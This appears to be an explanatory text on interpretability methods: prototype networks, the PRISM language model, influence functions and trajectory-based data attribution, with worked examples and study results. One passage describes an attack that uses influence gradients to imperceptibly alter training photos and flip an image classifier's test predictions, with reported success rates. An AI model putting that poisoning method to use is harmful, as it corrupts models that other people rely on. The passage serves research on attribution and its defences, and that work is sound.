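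For image A, the royal beak alone doesn't guarantee the classification. The other four similarities could be as high as 8, and in the worst case emperor would outscore royal by 216 to 120. The next prototype on the list is the emperor's neck patch, with a similarity of 3. Adding it limits the remaining similarities to at most 3, so royal scores higher even in the worst case, by 95 to 81. The guarantee therefore depends on a prototype that supports the wrong answer, because its low similarity rules out strong evidence for emperor from the remaining prototypes.

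Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on seven datasets, with ten prototypes per class, and counted how many similarities an explanation needed on average.

| Dataset | Prototypes in the network | Needed, correct predictions | Needed, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
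| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On every dataset except MNIST, the average was above ten. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all standard ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading, because they leave out prototypes that the prediction needs. They also tried to shorten the explanations with geometry. Since the distances between prototypes are fixed, knowing how far a patch is from one prototype limits how far it can be from the others. On CIFAR-10, this cut the average number of comparisons for a correct prediction from 36.9 to 6.6. On the bird photos, a correct prediction needed about 671 comparisons, each involving one of 49 patches.

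The standard is demanding because the worst case may combine similarities that no real photo would produce. For realistic images, fewer prototypes might be enough to settle the prediction. Still, 217 bird patches are too many to read to understand one prediction, and an explanation that shows only ten of them does not guarantee that those ten settle it. Wrong predictions needed much longer explanations, so an unusually long one could be a sign that the prediction is unreliable.

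### Prototypes in a language model

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, while a bird classifier chooses among 200 species once per photo. If every prototype had its own weight for every token, 16,384 prototypes and the 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary would require about 823 million weights, more than half the size of the largest model that Ley and colleagues trained. Their design, PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling), instead represents each prototype as a vector of 1,600 numbers in the activation space of the last hidden layer, which takes 26 million parameters in total.

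To predict the next token, PRISM first computes the last hidden layer's activation vector z, as an ordinary model would. It then takes the cosine similarity between z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the k highest, for example 32. These become the activations aᵢ of the prototypes pᵢ. The sum Σ aᵢpᵢ approximates z, and the residual r is whatever the sum misses. The model's output matrix W, which turns a hidden vector into one score per token, gives

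token scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ (W pᵢ).

Each W pᵢ is a fixed list of scores, so a given prototype always favours the same tokens, and aᵢ sets how strongly.

Ley and colleagues show this on a small model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When the prompt says that a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", 16 prototypes become active. One mostly raises the score of "bit", as in "a little bit". Another raises the scores of "help" and "work", and a third raises those of "love", "care" and words similar to "patience", such as "kindness". For each prototype, the user can look up the training passages where it was most active.

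PRISM's training loss includes a penalty on the size of the residual and two clustering terms, counterparts of Li and colleagues' R₁ and R₂, which pull prototypes towards token activations and token activations towards prototypes. Without the clustering terms, the prototype that contributed most to predicting "cake" in one story favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With them, it favoured "cake", "pastry" and "batter", while the average loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM doesn't replace its prototypes with real training examples. Ley and colleagues treat a prototype as the centre of a cluster because a position in a text has one recorded next token but usually many plausible ones.

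The prototypes influence the prediction less than in ProtoPNet. The residual and the prototypes' sum always add up to z, so the token scores equal Wz, which is what an ordinary output layer would compute from the same vector. The prototypes affect predictions by shaping z during training, and at prediction time they split the result into readable parts. The prototypes' part accounts for most of the result. In the TinyStories model, removing it raised the loss by 8.08, while removing the residual raised it by 0.64.

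A developer can also change the output by scaling the contributions of individual prototypes. Ley and colleagues found that 86 of the 16,384 prototypes made sexual vocabulary more likely, and suppressed them during generation. Another language model rated the sexual content of the text on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average rating fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while its rating of text quality was almost unchanged.

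### The loss in quality

Ley and colleagues trained PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, along with ordinary GPT-style models of the same sizes. The table compares them after 10 billion tokens of training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better, and the benchmark figure is the average accuracy in percent on seven standard tests.

| Training text | Parameters | Perplexity, GPT | Perplexity, PRISM | Benchmarks, GPT | Benchmarks, PRISM |
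|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124 million | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 350 million | 17.83 | 20.22 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 760 million | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6 billion | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.6 billion | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

PRISM's perplexity is 5 to 15 percent higher in every row. The benchmark gap is at most 2.4 points and disappears for the largest FineWeb-Edu model. But that model came from a later run with twice as many prototypes and far fewer active at once, and on Nemotron-CC a model of the same size still fell behind, so these results don't show that the gap closes with size.

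The gap looks larger when measured in extra training. On Nemotron-CC, PRISM needed between 40 and 50 billion tokens to reach the perplexity that the ordinary model reached after 10 billion. On FineWeb-Edu, it needed fewer than 20 billion. In the largest model, the prototype layer adds only 1.7 percent more parameters and slows training by less than 3 percent. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the constraints that the extra loss terms place on the model.

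### Attribution through the prototypes

The training passages listed beside a prototype are only examples similar to it. To estimate a training token's influence, Ley and colleagues calculate how the token would move the prototypes and how that movement would change the prediction being explained. Each token affects only the few prototypes active for it, so the program can store a short record for every position in the training text and doesn't have to compute new gradients for the training data for each query.

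The test used a TinyStories model with 124 million parameters and five query texts. With the stored records, the method ran a query 470 times faster than EK-FAC, a well-known way of approximating the curvature that influence functions require. It was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC without the records. The fastest version found roughly 80 percent of the training sequences that the full calculation over the prototypes ranked highest.

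The method's speed is better established than its accuracy. Its rankings overlapped substantially with those of EK-FAC, but EK-FAC is also an estimate, and Ley and colleagues didn't retrain the model without the top-ranked texts. Their calculation also holds the rest of the network fixed, although a training text changes the earlier layers too, which determine which prototypes become active. It is therefore unknown how well the scores match the leave-one-out effect.

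### Why the choice comes before training

All these designs shape the network's vectors during training so that comparisons with prototypes work. ProtoPNet can start from layers trained on other photos, but it keeps training them together with the prototypes. Someone who wants to know why an existing language model gave an answer can't add the comparisons afterwards and assume the model had been using them.

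Ley and colleagues tried adding prototypes to a finished TinyStories model. They replaced its output layer with PRISM's and trained the new layer, in some runs with a small extra layer before it. The loss stayed about the same, but the prototypes were much further from real training examples than when PRISM was trained from scratch. On a scale where 1 means that every prototype points in the same direction as some token's activation vector, the best of these models reached 0.47, compared with 0.99 for PRISM trained from scratch. The prototypes also carried at most 72 percent of the support for the correct token, compared with 94 percent. Because the output layer had changed, even a good explanation would have described the new model, not the original.

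A developer therefore has to accept the extra parameters, storage and loss in quality before knowing which outputs will need explaining. It is hard to predict how large these will be for models much larger than 1.6 billion parameters. The prototype layer becomes relatively smaller as models grow. Adding 16,384 prototypes increases the parameter count of the smallest PRISM model by 10 percent and that of the largest by 1.7 percent. The attribution records grow with the training data. With 32 active prototypes per token and two bytes each for a prototype's number and its activation, the records for 50 billion tokens take up 6.4 terabytes, excluding the other information they contain. The loss in quality is harder to predict, since it already differs considerably between the two comparisons at 1.6 billion parameters.

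## How influence functions estimate the effect of one example

Influence functions need no special architecture, so a developer can apply them to an existing model. They estimate the effect of leaving one example out of training, using the gradients for that example and the query, along with the curvature of the training loss. For a very small model, anyone can check the estimate against the true effect by hand.

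### From a small change in weight to a formula

Training looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over the n training examples,

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

Removing an example is an abrupt change, and calculus deals with gradual ones. The derivation therefore begins by giving one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

With ε = 0, these are the parameters of the trained model. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so they are the parameters of a model trained without z.

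The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Since the left side stays at zero as ε changes, its rate of change must also be zero. At ε = 0, this gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0,

where θ now stands for the trained parameters and H for the Hessian of R, the matrix of its second derivatives. Each entry of H is the rate at which one component of the gradient changes as one parameter moves. Solving for the parameter shift gives

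dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The inverse matrix H⁻¹ undoes multiplication by H. For a model with one parameter, it is 1/H. Koh and Liang credit this result to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

The rate is exact only at ε = 0. An influence function treats it as constant all the way to ε = −1/n, which gives an estimate of the parameter shift after removing z:

θ₋z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

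The last step is the chain rule. If f is the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on a query q, a small parameter shift changes f by the dot product of that shift with the gradient of f. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

Δ(z, q) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training example's gradient, ∇L(z, θ), measures how the loss on z changes with the parameters. In the trained model, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so removing z leaves the rest unbalanced. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that imbalance into a parameter shift. The shift is small in directions where the training loss rises steeply, because a small shift there is enough to make the remaining gradients cancel again, and large in directions where the loss is nearly flat. The query's gradient, ∇f(q, θ), then converts the shift into a change in the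 model's behaviour.

In Koh and Liang's formula for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the training example's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. This factor is 0.01 for an example that the model classifies correctly with 99 percent confidence and close to 1 for a badly misclassified one, so outliers can dominate the model. When Koh and Liang left the factor out in their test with handwritten 1s and 7s, many training images with almost no influence got high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, the scores did not identify the training 7s that made the right answer less likely.

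### The sign of the score

Papers differ on whether a helpful example gets a positive or a negative score. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to z, so their formula keeps the minus sign from the derivation. If f is the loss, a helpful example has a negative score because extra weight on it lowers the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing the example, so its formula has no minus sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) also reverses Koh and Liang's sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should make the model less confident in its prediction.

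Grosse and colleagues describe the effect of adding a new example rather than removing an old one. The two estimates have the same size and opposite signs because the formula is linear in ε. The sign also flips if f is the probability of the correct answer instead of the loss. Some papers define H as the Hessian of the total loss instead of the average loss, which removes the factor 1/n.

From here on, scores refer to removal and f is the loss on the query, so a positive score means that the example helped.

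### A regression with three points

The smallest useful test is a line through the origin, y = θx, fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). With the loss ½(θx − y)², the best slope is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x²:

θ = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643.

The gradient for one point is x(θx − y), and its second derivative is x². The average second derivative over the three points is H = 14/3, so (1/n)H⁻¹ = 1/14. Dividing a point's gradient by 14 therefore estimates the effect on θ of removing that point.

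For the third point, the gradient is 3 × (4.929 − 6) = −3.214, and the formula predicts a shift of −0.230. But the line fitted to the other two points has a slope of exactly 1, so the true shift is −0.643. The table gives the results for all three points.

| Removed point | Predicted shift in θ | True shift in θ | x²/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.046 | +0.049 | 0.07 |
| (2, 2) | +0.184 | +0.257 | 0.29 |
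| (3, 6) | −0.230 | −0.643 | 0.64 |

All the estimates have the right sign and rank the points correctly by the size of their effect. The estimate for the first point is nearly exact, but the estimate for the third point is little more than a third of the true shift.

### Leverage and the missing curvature

The error comes from the curvature. The formula divides by 14, the sum of x² over all three points, but the sum is only 5 once the third point is removed. The third point contributes 9 of the 14, so most of the curvature that limits the estimated change comes from the point being removed. In the derivation, this contribution appears in a term proportional to ε, which vanishes at ε = 0.

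The last column of the table is each point's leverage. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015) define leverage as the rate at which the fitted value at a point changes with that point's own y. If the third y rose from 6 to 7, the slope would rise by 3/14 and the fitted value at x = 3 by 9/14, or 0.64. For this model, dividing the predicted shift by 1 minus the leverage gives the exact shift. For the third point, this is −0.230 / (1 − 9/14) = −0.643, and for the first, 0.046 / (1 − 1/14) = 0.049.

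In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of fitted coefficients, so the three above add up to 1 because the model has one slope. With one coefficient and a million examples, the average leverage is one in a million, and the correction hardly matters unless a point is extreme. As the number of coefficients approaches the number of examples, the average leverage approaches 1, and the uncorrected estimate can be far too small.

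The exact correction is a Newton step, which approximates the loss by a quadratic function and jumps to that function's lowest point. The step is exact for least squares because the loss is itself quadratic. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) compare influence functions with Newton steps taken on the loss without the removed examples, using the updated Hessian. They prove error bounds for logistic regression on random data with far more examples than parameters. For a single removed example, the influence function's error exceeds the Newton step's by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. However, a Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every removal, while an influence function uses the same inverse for all of them.

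Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, therefore apply the leverage correction to each example separately. In logistic regression, this takes little extra computation, because the leverage comes from the inverse Hessian that the influence function already uses. They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training data from classifiers of photos, emails and sounds, retrained them, and compared the true changes with the estimates. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect, while the rescaled ones came close to it. The two methods gave similar estimates when there were many more examples than parameters, or when a strong penalty on large weights supplied most of the curvature.

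Both kinds of estimate add up the effects of the individual examples in a group. In the regression, this underestimates the effect of removing the first two points together. Only (3, 6) remains, so the slope rises to 2, a shift of 0.357, but the ordinary estimates add up to 0.230 and the rescaled ones to 0.307. Each rescaled estimate accounts for the curvature lost with its own point, but not for the curvature lost with the other.

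### Carrying the shift to a query

Suppose the query is (2, 4), with the loss ½(2θ − 4)². The fitted line gives 3.286 at x = 2, so the loss is 0.255. Its gradient with respect to θ is 2(2θ − 4) = −1.429, so a higher slope would lower the loss. The formula predicts that removing the third point would change the loss by −1.429 × −0.230, an increase of 0.33. The slope actually falls to 1, so the line gives 2 where the target is 4, and the loss rises to 2.00, an increase of 1.74.

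The positive score correctly indicates that the example helped, but the true effect is more than five times the estimate. Correcting the parameter shift with the leverage raises the estimate only to −1.429 × −0.643 = 0.92. The remaining 0.83 arises because the query's loss is also curved. It gets steeper as the slope moves away from 2, but the chain rule uses the gradient at the starting point.

The same shortcut can also exaggerate an effect. If (2, 2) is removed, the formula predicts that the query's loss will fall by 0.262, but it actually falls by 0.235. The predicted fall is impossible, because the loss starts at 0.255 and can't be negative.

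### What the derivation assumes

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum. Without one, "the model trained without z" could mean many different models. Even the two-parameter model y = abx has this problem, because it fits the three points equally well with a = 1 and b = 1.643 or with a = 2 and b = 0.821. Changing a and b while keeping their product the same doesn't change the loss, so the Hessian has a direction with no curvature and can't be inverted. A strictly convex loss, whose graph is shaped like a single bowl, has at most one minimum. For the inverse to exist, the curvature at that minimum must also be positive in every direction.

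The derivation sets the gradient to zero, so training must also have reached the minimum. Developers often stop earlier, to save computation or to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely. Koh and Liang considered parameters near a minimum where some gradient remains. A Newton step after changing z's weight then has two parts. The first continues the unfinished training and is the same for every example. The second is roughly the usual influence term for z. Scores can therefore still distinguish between examples if the remaining gradient is small.

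The estimate requires a loss smooth enough to have second derivatives and a small change in the example's weight. Removing one of 55,000 images is usually a small change, unlike removing one of three points. But even in a large dataset, removing an unusual example can be a large change, because that example may provide almost all the loss's curvature in some direction.

Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. If the Hessian has directions with zero or negative curvature, Koh and Liang add a small positive number λ to its diagonal, a step called damping. Enough damping makes the matrix invertible, and the effect is similar to a penalty for moving far from the trained parameters. The estimate then depends on λ as well as on the data and the model.

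### How the estimates compared with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested their estimates on logistic regression with handwritten digits, where the assumptions hold. The model had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits, and was trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on the loss for that image. They retrained the model without each of these 500 images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

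They also tried a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits. Its loss is not bowl-shaped, and the network still hadn't converged after 500,000 training steps, so they used damping with λ = 0.01. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

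The result is encouraging for a network that breaks several of the assumptions, but the test favoured the method in two ways. After removing each image, Koh and Liang continued training from the finished parameters for 30,000 steps instead of starting again from random ones. This measures how the existing solution changes and avoids the risk that a new run would reach a different one. They also removed only images that the formula had ranked highly, so the test couldn't reveal influential images that the formula had missed.

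Koh and Liang's third test used a linear support vector machine, which violates the smoothness assumption. Its hinge loss is max(0, 1 − s), where s is larger the more clearly the model gets an example right. The loss falls in a straight line until s reaches 1 and is zero from there on, so its second derivative contains no information about how close an example is to the kink at s = 1. The influence estimates were much too large. Koh and Liang then kept the original model but replaced the kink with a smooth bend when calculating influence. The correlation between the new estimates and the results of retraining was 0.95 with a very sharp bend and 0.91 with a softer one.

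### Bad labels, bad samples and attacks

The first practical use was finding mislabelled data. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 percent of the 4,147 emails used to train a spam filter, then used influence functions to estimate how much the loss on each email would rise if that email were left out of training. A mislabelled email tends to score highly because a model trained on the other emails would predict a different label. Across 40 repeats, checking emails in order of this score found the flipped labels and restored the filter's accuracy with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or picking emails at random. The flipped labels were chosen at random, though, and errors that follow a consistent pattern could be harder to find because the model could learn the same wrong label from similar emails.

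Influence can also trace a model's errors to an unrepresentative sample. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The original data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then mispredicted many children in the test set. The coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence for a misclassified child, the four training children scored 30 to 40 times higher in absolute value than any other patient. The three who had returned made the prediction worse, while the fourth improved it.

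Koh and Liang compared two models that distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 training photos of each. One was an Inception network, a large image classifier, with all layers frozen except the last. The other was a support vector machine that compares photos pixel by pixel. Both correctly recognized a test photo of a fish. The support vector machine relied on training photos with similar pixels, and most fish close to the test photo helped the prediction while most dogs hurt it. For the Inception network, photos of either animal could help or hurt, and some of the most helpful were of dogs that the network represented very differently from the test fish.

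An attacker can use the same calculation. Differentiating the influence with respect to a training photo's pixels shows how to alter the photo so that the loss on a chosen test photo rises as much as possible. Koh and Liang repeatedly made such changes to training photos, retraining the Inception network's last layer each time, and kept the changes so small that the pixels still rounded to the same 8-bit values. Before the attack, the network classified 591 of 600 test photos correctly. Altering one training photo per test photo flipped 335 of those 591 predictions, or 57 percent. Altering two flipped 77 percent, and altering ten flipped all but one. The alterations barely changed the pixels but greatly changed the activations that feed the last layer, so checking those activations might detect the attack.

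The spam filter, the hospital model and the last layer of the Inception network are all forms of logistic regression, so they come close to meeting the assumptions. These results show how accurate influence estimates can be used. Only the small digit network tests whether the estimates stay accurate when all of a network's layers are trained together.

### Why the inverse Hessian is out of reach

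A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Calculating the matrix takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes on the order of p³. The table shows how quickly these requirements grow, assuming four bytes per entry and a machine that performs 100 trillion operations per second. The two largest sizes are those of language models that Grosse and colleagues studied.

| Parameters | Entries in the Hessian | Storage | Time to invert |
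|---|---|---|---|
| 7,840 | 61 million | 0.25 gigabytes | under 0.01 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 4 terabytes | 2.8 hours |
| 10 million | 100 trillion | 400 terabytes | 116 days |
| 810 million | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 million terabytes | 168,000 years |
| 52 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 11 billion terabytes | 45 billion years |

The digit classifier fits easily on a laptop, but a network with 10 million parameters, small by current standards, needs 400 terabytes for one matrix. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it is enough, but that half still takes 200 terabytes.

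The formula requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient, not the inverse itself. Koh and Liang estimated that product in a series of steps, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient, and then took its dot product with the gradient of every training example. Grosse and colleagues note that an accurate result often takes thousands of these steps.

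## What an influence score means in a deep network

Deep networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence formula. Researchers who compared influence scores for such networks with the results of retraining often found little agreement. Some concluded that the scores are unreliable, and others concluded that they accurately measure something other than the leave-one-out effect.

### Where the derivation fails

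Multiplying a training example's gradient by the inverse Hessian divides each component by the curvature of the loss in that direction. If the gradient has a component of 0.1 in each of three directions, with curvatures of 2, 0.001 and −0.5, the formula gives parameter shifts proportional to 0.05, 100 and −0.2. The nearly flat direction dominates, although no real training run would move that far. Where the curvature is negative, the shift has the wrong sign because the formula finds a maximum of the loss instead of a minimum. Adding a damping term of λ = 0.01 to each curvature reduces the 100 to about 9 but leaves the last shift negative.

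Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which is the curvature the loss would have if the network's outputs changed linearly with its parameters. This curvature is never negative with the usual losses, but it can be zero, so they keep the damping.

Retraining is also an imperfect check on influence scores. If the original run stopped early, training for longer changes the model even when the data stay the same. Runs with different random seeds also produce different networks, which can hide a small effect. Suppose the probability of a correct answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, and removing one text lowers it by 0.001. A researcher would need about 7,200 runs with the text and 7,200 without it for that difference to be twice its standard error.

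### Testing the scores on deeper networks

Koh and Liang's encouraging result came from a network with 2,616 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether it holds for other networks. They began with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They measured how well influence scores agreed with retraining using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

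For larger networks, they picked the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores and retrained the network without one of them at a time, starting from the trained parameters. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photos (CIFAR-10).

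| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photos, highest loss | Photos, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations mostly fall as the networks get deeper, but not always for the reasons found on Iris. For ResNet18 on the highest-loss photo, the correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.69 without weight decay. The correlations also varied greatly with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small network. They were much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of influence than for those at the top, so Koh and Liang's choice of the highest-ranked images had probably made the method look better than it was.

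On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photos, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test photos. But the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training on all the data for two more passes, the loss on one of the test photos fell by 0.679. Removing a single photo would probably have a much smaller effect, so the low correlations may reflect noise in the comparison more than the quality of the scores.

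### What the scores approximate

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) divided the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining from scratch into five parts. They started with retraining and changed one thing at a time until they arrived at the influence estimate.

| Source of disagreement | Change to the calculation |
|---|---|
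| Warm start | Continue from the finished parameters, not the original random ones |
| Proximity | Penalize moving away from the finished parameters, as damping does |
| Non-convergence | Replace the training loss with one that the finished parameters already minimize |
| Linearization | Replace the exact solution with a straight-line estimate |
| Solver | Calculate that estimate only approximately |

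In most of the networks they tested, the last two parts were at least ten times smaller than the others. Influence functions therefore came close to the solution reached after the first three changes, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of an example z, it gives the parameters θ that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

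where θₛ stands for the finished parameters. The second term pushes the model to do worse on z. The last one keeps the parameters close to where they were, and the first keeps the predictions on the training examples close to what they were. It measures the change in predictions with the Bregman divergence. If y is the new output for an example, yₛ the old one and ℓ the loss as a function of the output, then

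D(y, yₛ) = ℓ(y) − ℓ(yₛ) − ∇ℓ(yₛ) · (y − yₛ).

This is the part of the change in loss that a linear approximation at the old output misses. With the loss ½(y − t)², it reduces to ½(y − yₛ)², which does not depend on the correct answer t. The model is now trained to match its own earlier predictions instead of the labels, so further training does not reduce the loss.

In the regression on (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the best slope is 1.643, but suppose training stopped at 1.5. Training to the minimum without (1, 1) gives a slope of 1.692, an increase of 0.192. Training to the minimum on all three points would have produced most of that increase, 0.143. The proximal Bregman response without damping gives a slope of 1.538, an increase of 0.038, and the influence formula predicts 0.036. Bae and colleagues argue that in such cases the influence estimate is more useful than retraining because it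 leaves out the effect of longer training.

They also removed 20 randomly chosen training examples from the handwritten digits, one at a time, and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the results of three kinds of actual calculation. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from finished parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
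| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 examples, a single correlation is imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is hard to attribute to chance. The two studies disagree about whether the starting point for retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and from the finished parameters gave similar results, while Bae and colleagues found that the difference between the two was one of the main reasons influence scores did not match the results of retraining from scratch.

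### What the new question leaves out

The proximal Bregman response estimates how a finished model would change if someone edited it slightly to make it worse on one example while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. This is often enough to find mislabelled data, and Bae and colleagues point out that many uses of influence functions don't need the exact result of retraining.

The edit can't show what would happen if a book were left out of the next training run, because it starts from a network that the book has already helped to form. Without the book, the new model might learn the same facts from other texts or settle on a quite different solution. A text that mattered early in training could also get a low score if its gradient is now close to zero.

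The answer also depends on λ. A smaller value lets the model move further from its finished state in flat directions, so two researchers who choose different values can get different rankings from the same model. A high correlation with the proximal Bregman response confirms only that the calculation solves the redefined problem. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) recommends stating the target separately from the method that approximates it. By that standard, "influence" is too vague a description of what a score measures.

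### Adding up the steps of training

Another group of methods keeps the original question and follows the training run itself. The simplest is TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. A training step on example z with step size η changes the loss on query q by approximately −η ∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(q, θ). TracIn adds up these reductions over the saved checkpoints θₖ:

TracIn(z, q) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(q, θₖ).

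A positive score means that training on z tended to lower the loss on q. If the dot products at three checkpoints are 4, 1 and −0.5 and the step size is always 0.1, the score is 0.45. The example lowered the loss early in training and raised it slightly later. A score computed only from the finished model would not show this change.

TracIn needs no Hessian, but it requires a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. A million examples and five checkpoints require five million gradients, plus five for each query. Storing the training gradients makes later queries faster but takes an enormous amount of space. Basu and colleagues note that methods of this kind work well for interpreting predictions but cannot estimate the effect of removing a training example, as influence functions can. TracIn adds up the immediate effects of training steps and ignores how later training changes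 those effects.

Unrolled differentiation includes those later effects. Let rₜ be the estimated shift in the parameters at step t if z had been missing from the start. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the next shift as

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + (η/B) ∇L(z, θₜ),

where I is the identity matrix, Hₜ the Hessian of the current batch and B the number of examples in it. The last term appears only when the batch contains z. The factor I − ηHₜ describes how the next step shrinks or enlarges the existing shift. In a direction where ηH is 0.1, a shift loses a tenth of its size at every step, and only 0.5 percent of it is left after 50 steps. In a flat direction it stays.

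This also explains where the inverse Hessian comes from. In a direction with constant curvature h and gradient component g, each step adds ηg/n on average and multiplies the earlier total by 1 − ηh. After K steps the total is

(g/nh) (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ).

With enough training, the second factor approaches 1, leaving the influence formula. With little training or very low curvature, the total is close to ηKg/n, which stays finite even if h is zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove more generally that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training lasts long enough. Their proof doesn't require a bowl-shaped loss. They note that unrolling tends to work better than influence functions in experiments but takes more computation.

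SOURCE, which Bae, Lin, Lorraine and Grosse published in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each. This lets it use a formula like the one above for each segment instead of going through every step. It then carries each segment's shift through the following segments. SOURCE needs roughly one influence calculation per segment, so the amount of computation grows with the number of segments rather than the number of steps. It can account for early stopping and for separate stages of training, but its accuracy depends on how steady the curvature is within a segment.

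### Errors along the way

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of SGD-influence, a form of unrolling that keeps the curvature terms TracIn leaves out. They removed an example from a single training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and compared the change in loss with the estimate.

Much of the error came from assuming the wrong update rule. The formula assumes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is proportional to the current gradient. But developers usually train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the true effects at each network's highest and lowest learning rates (step size η).

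| Network | Learning rate | Formula for SGD | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
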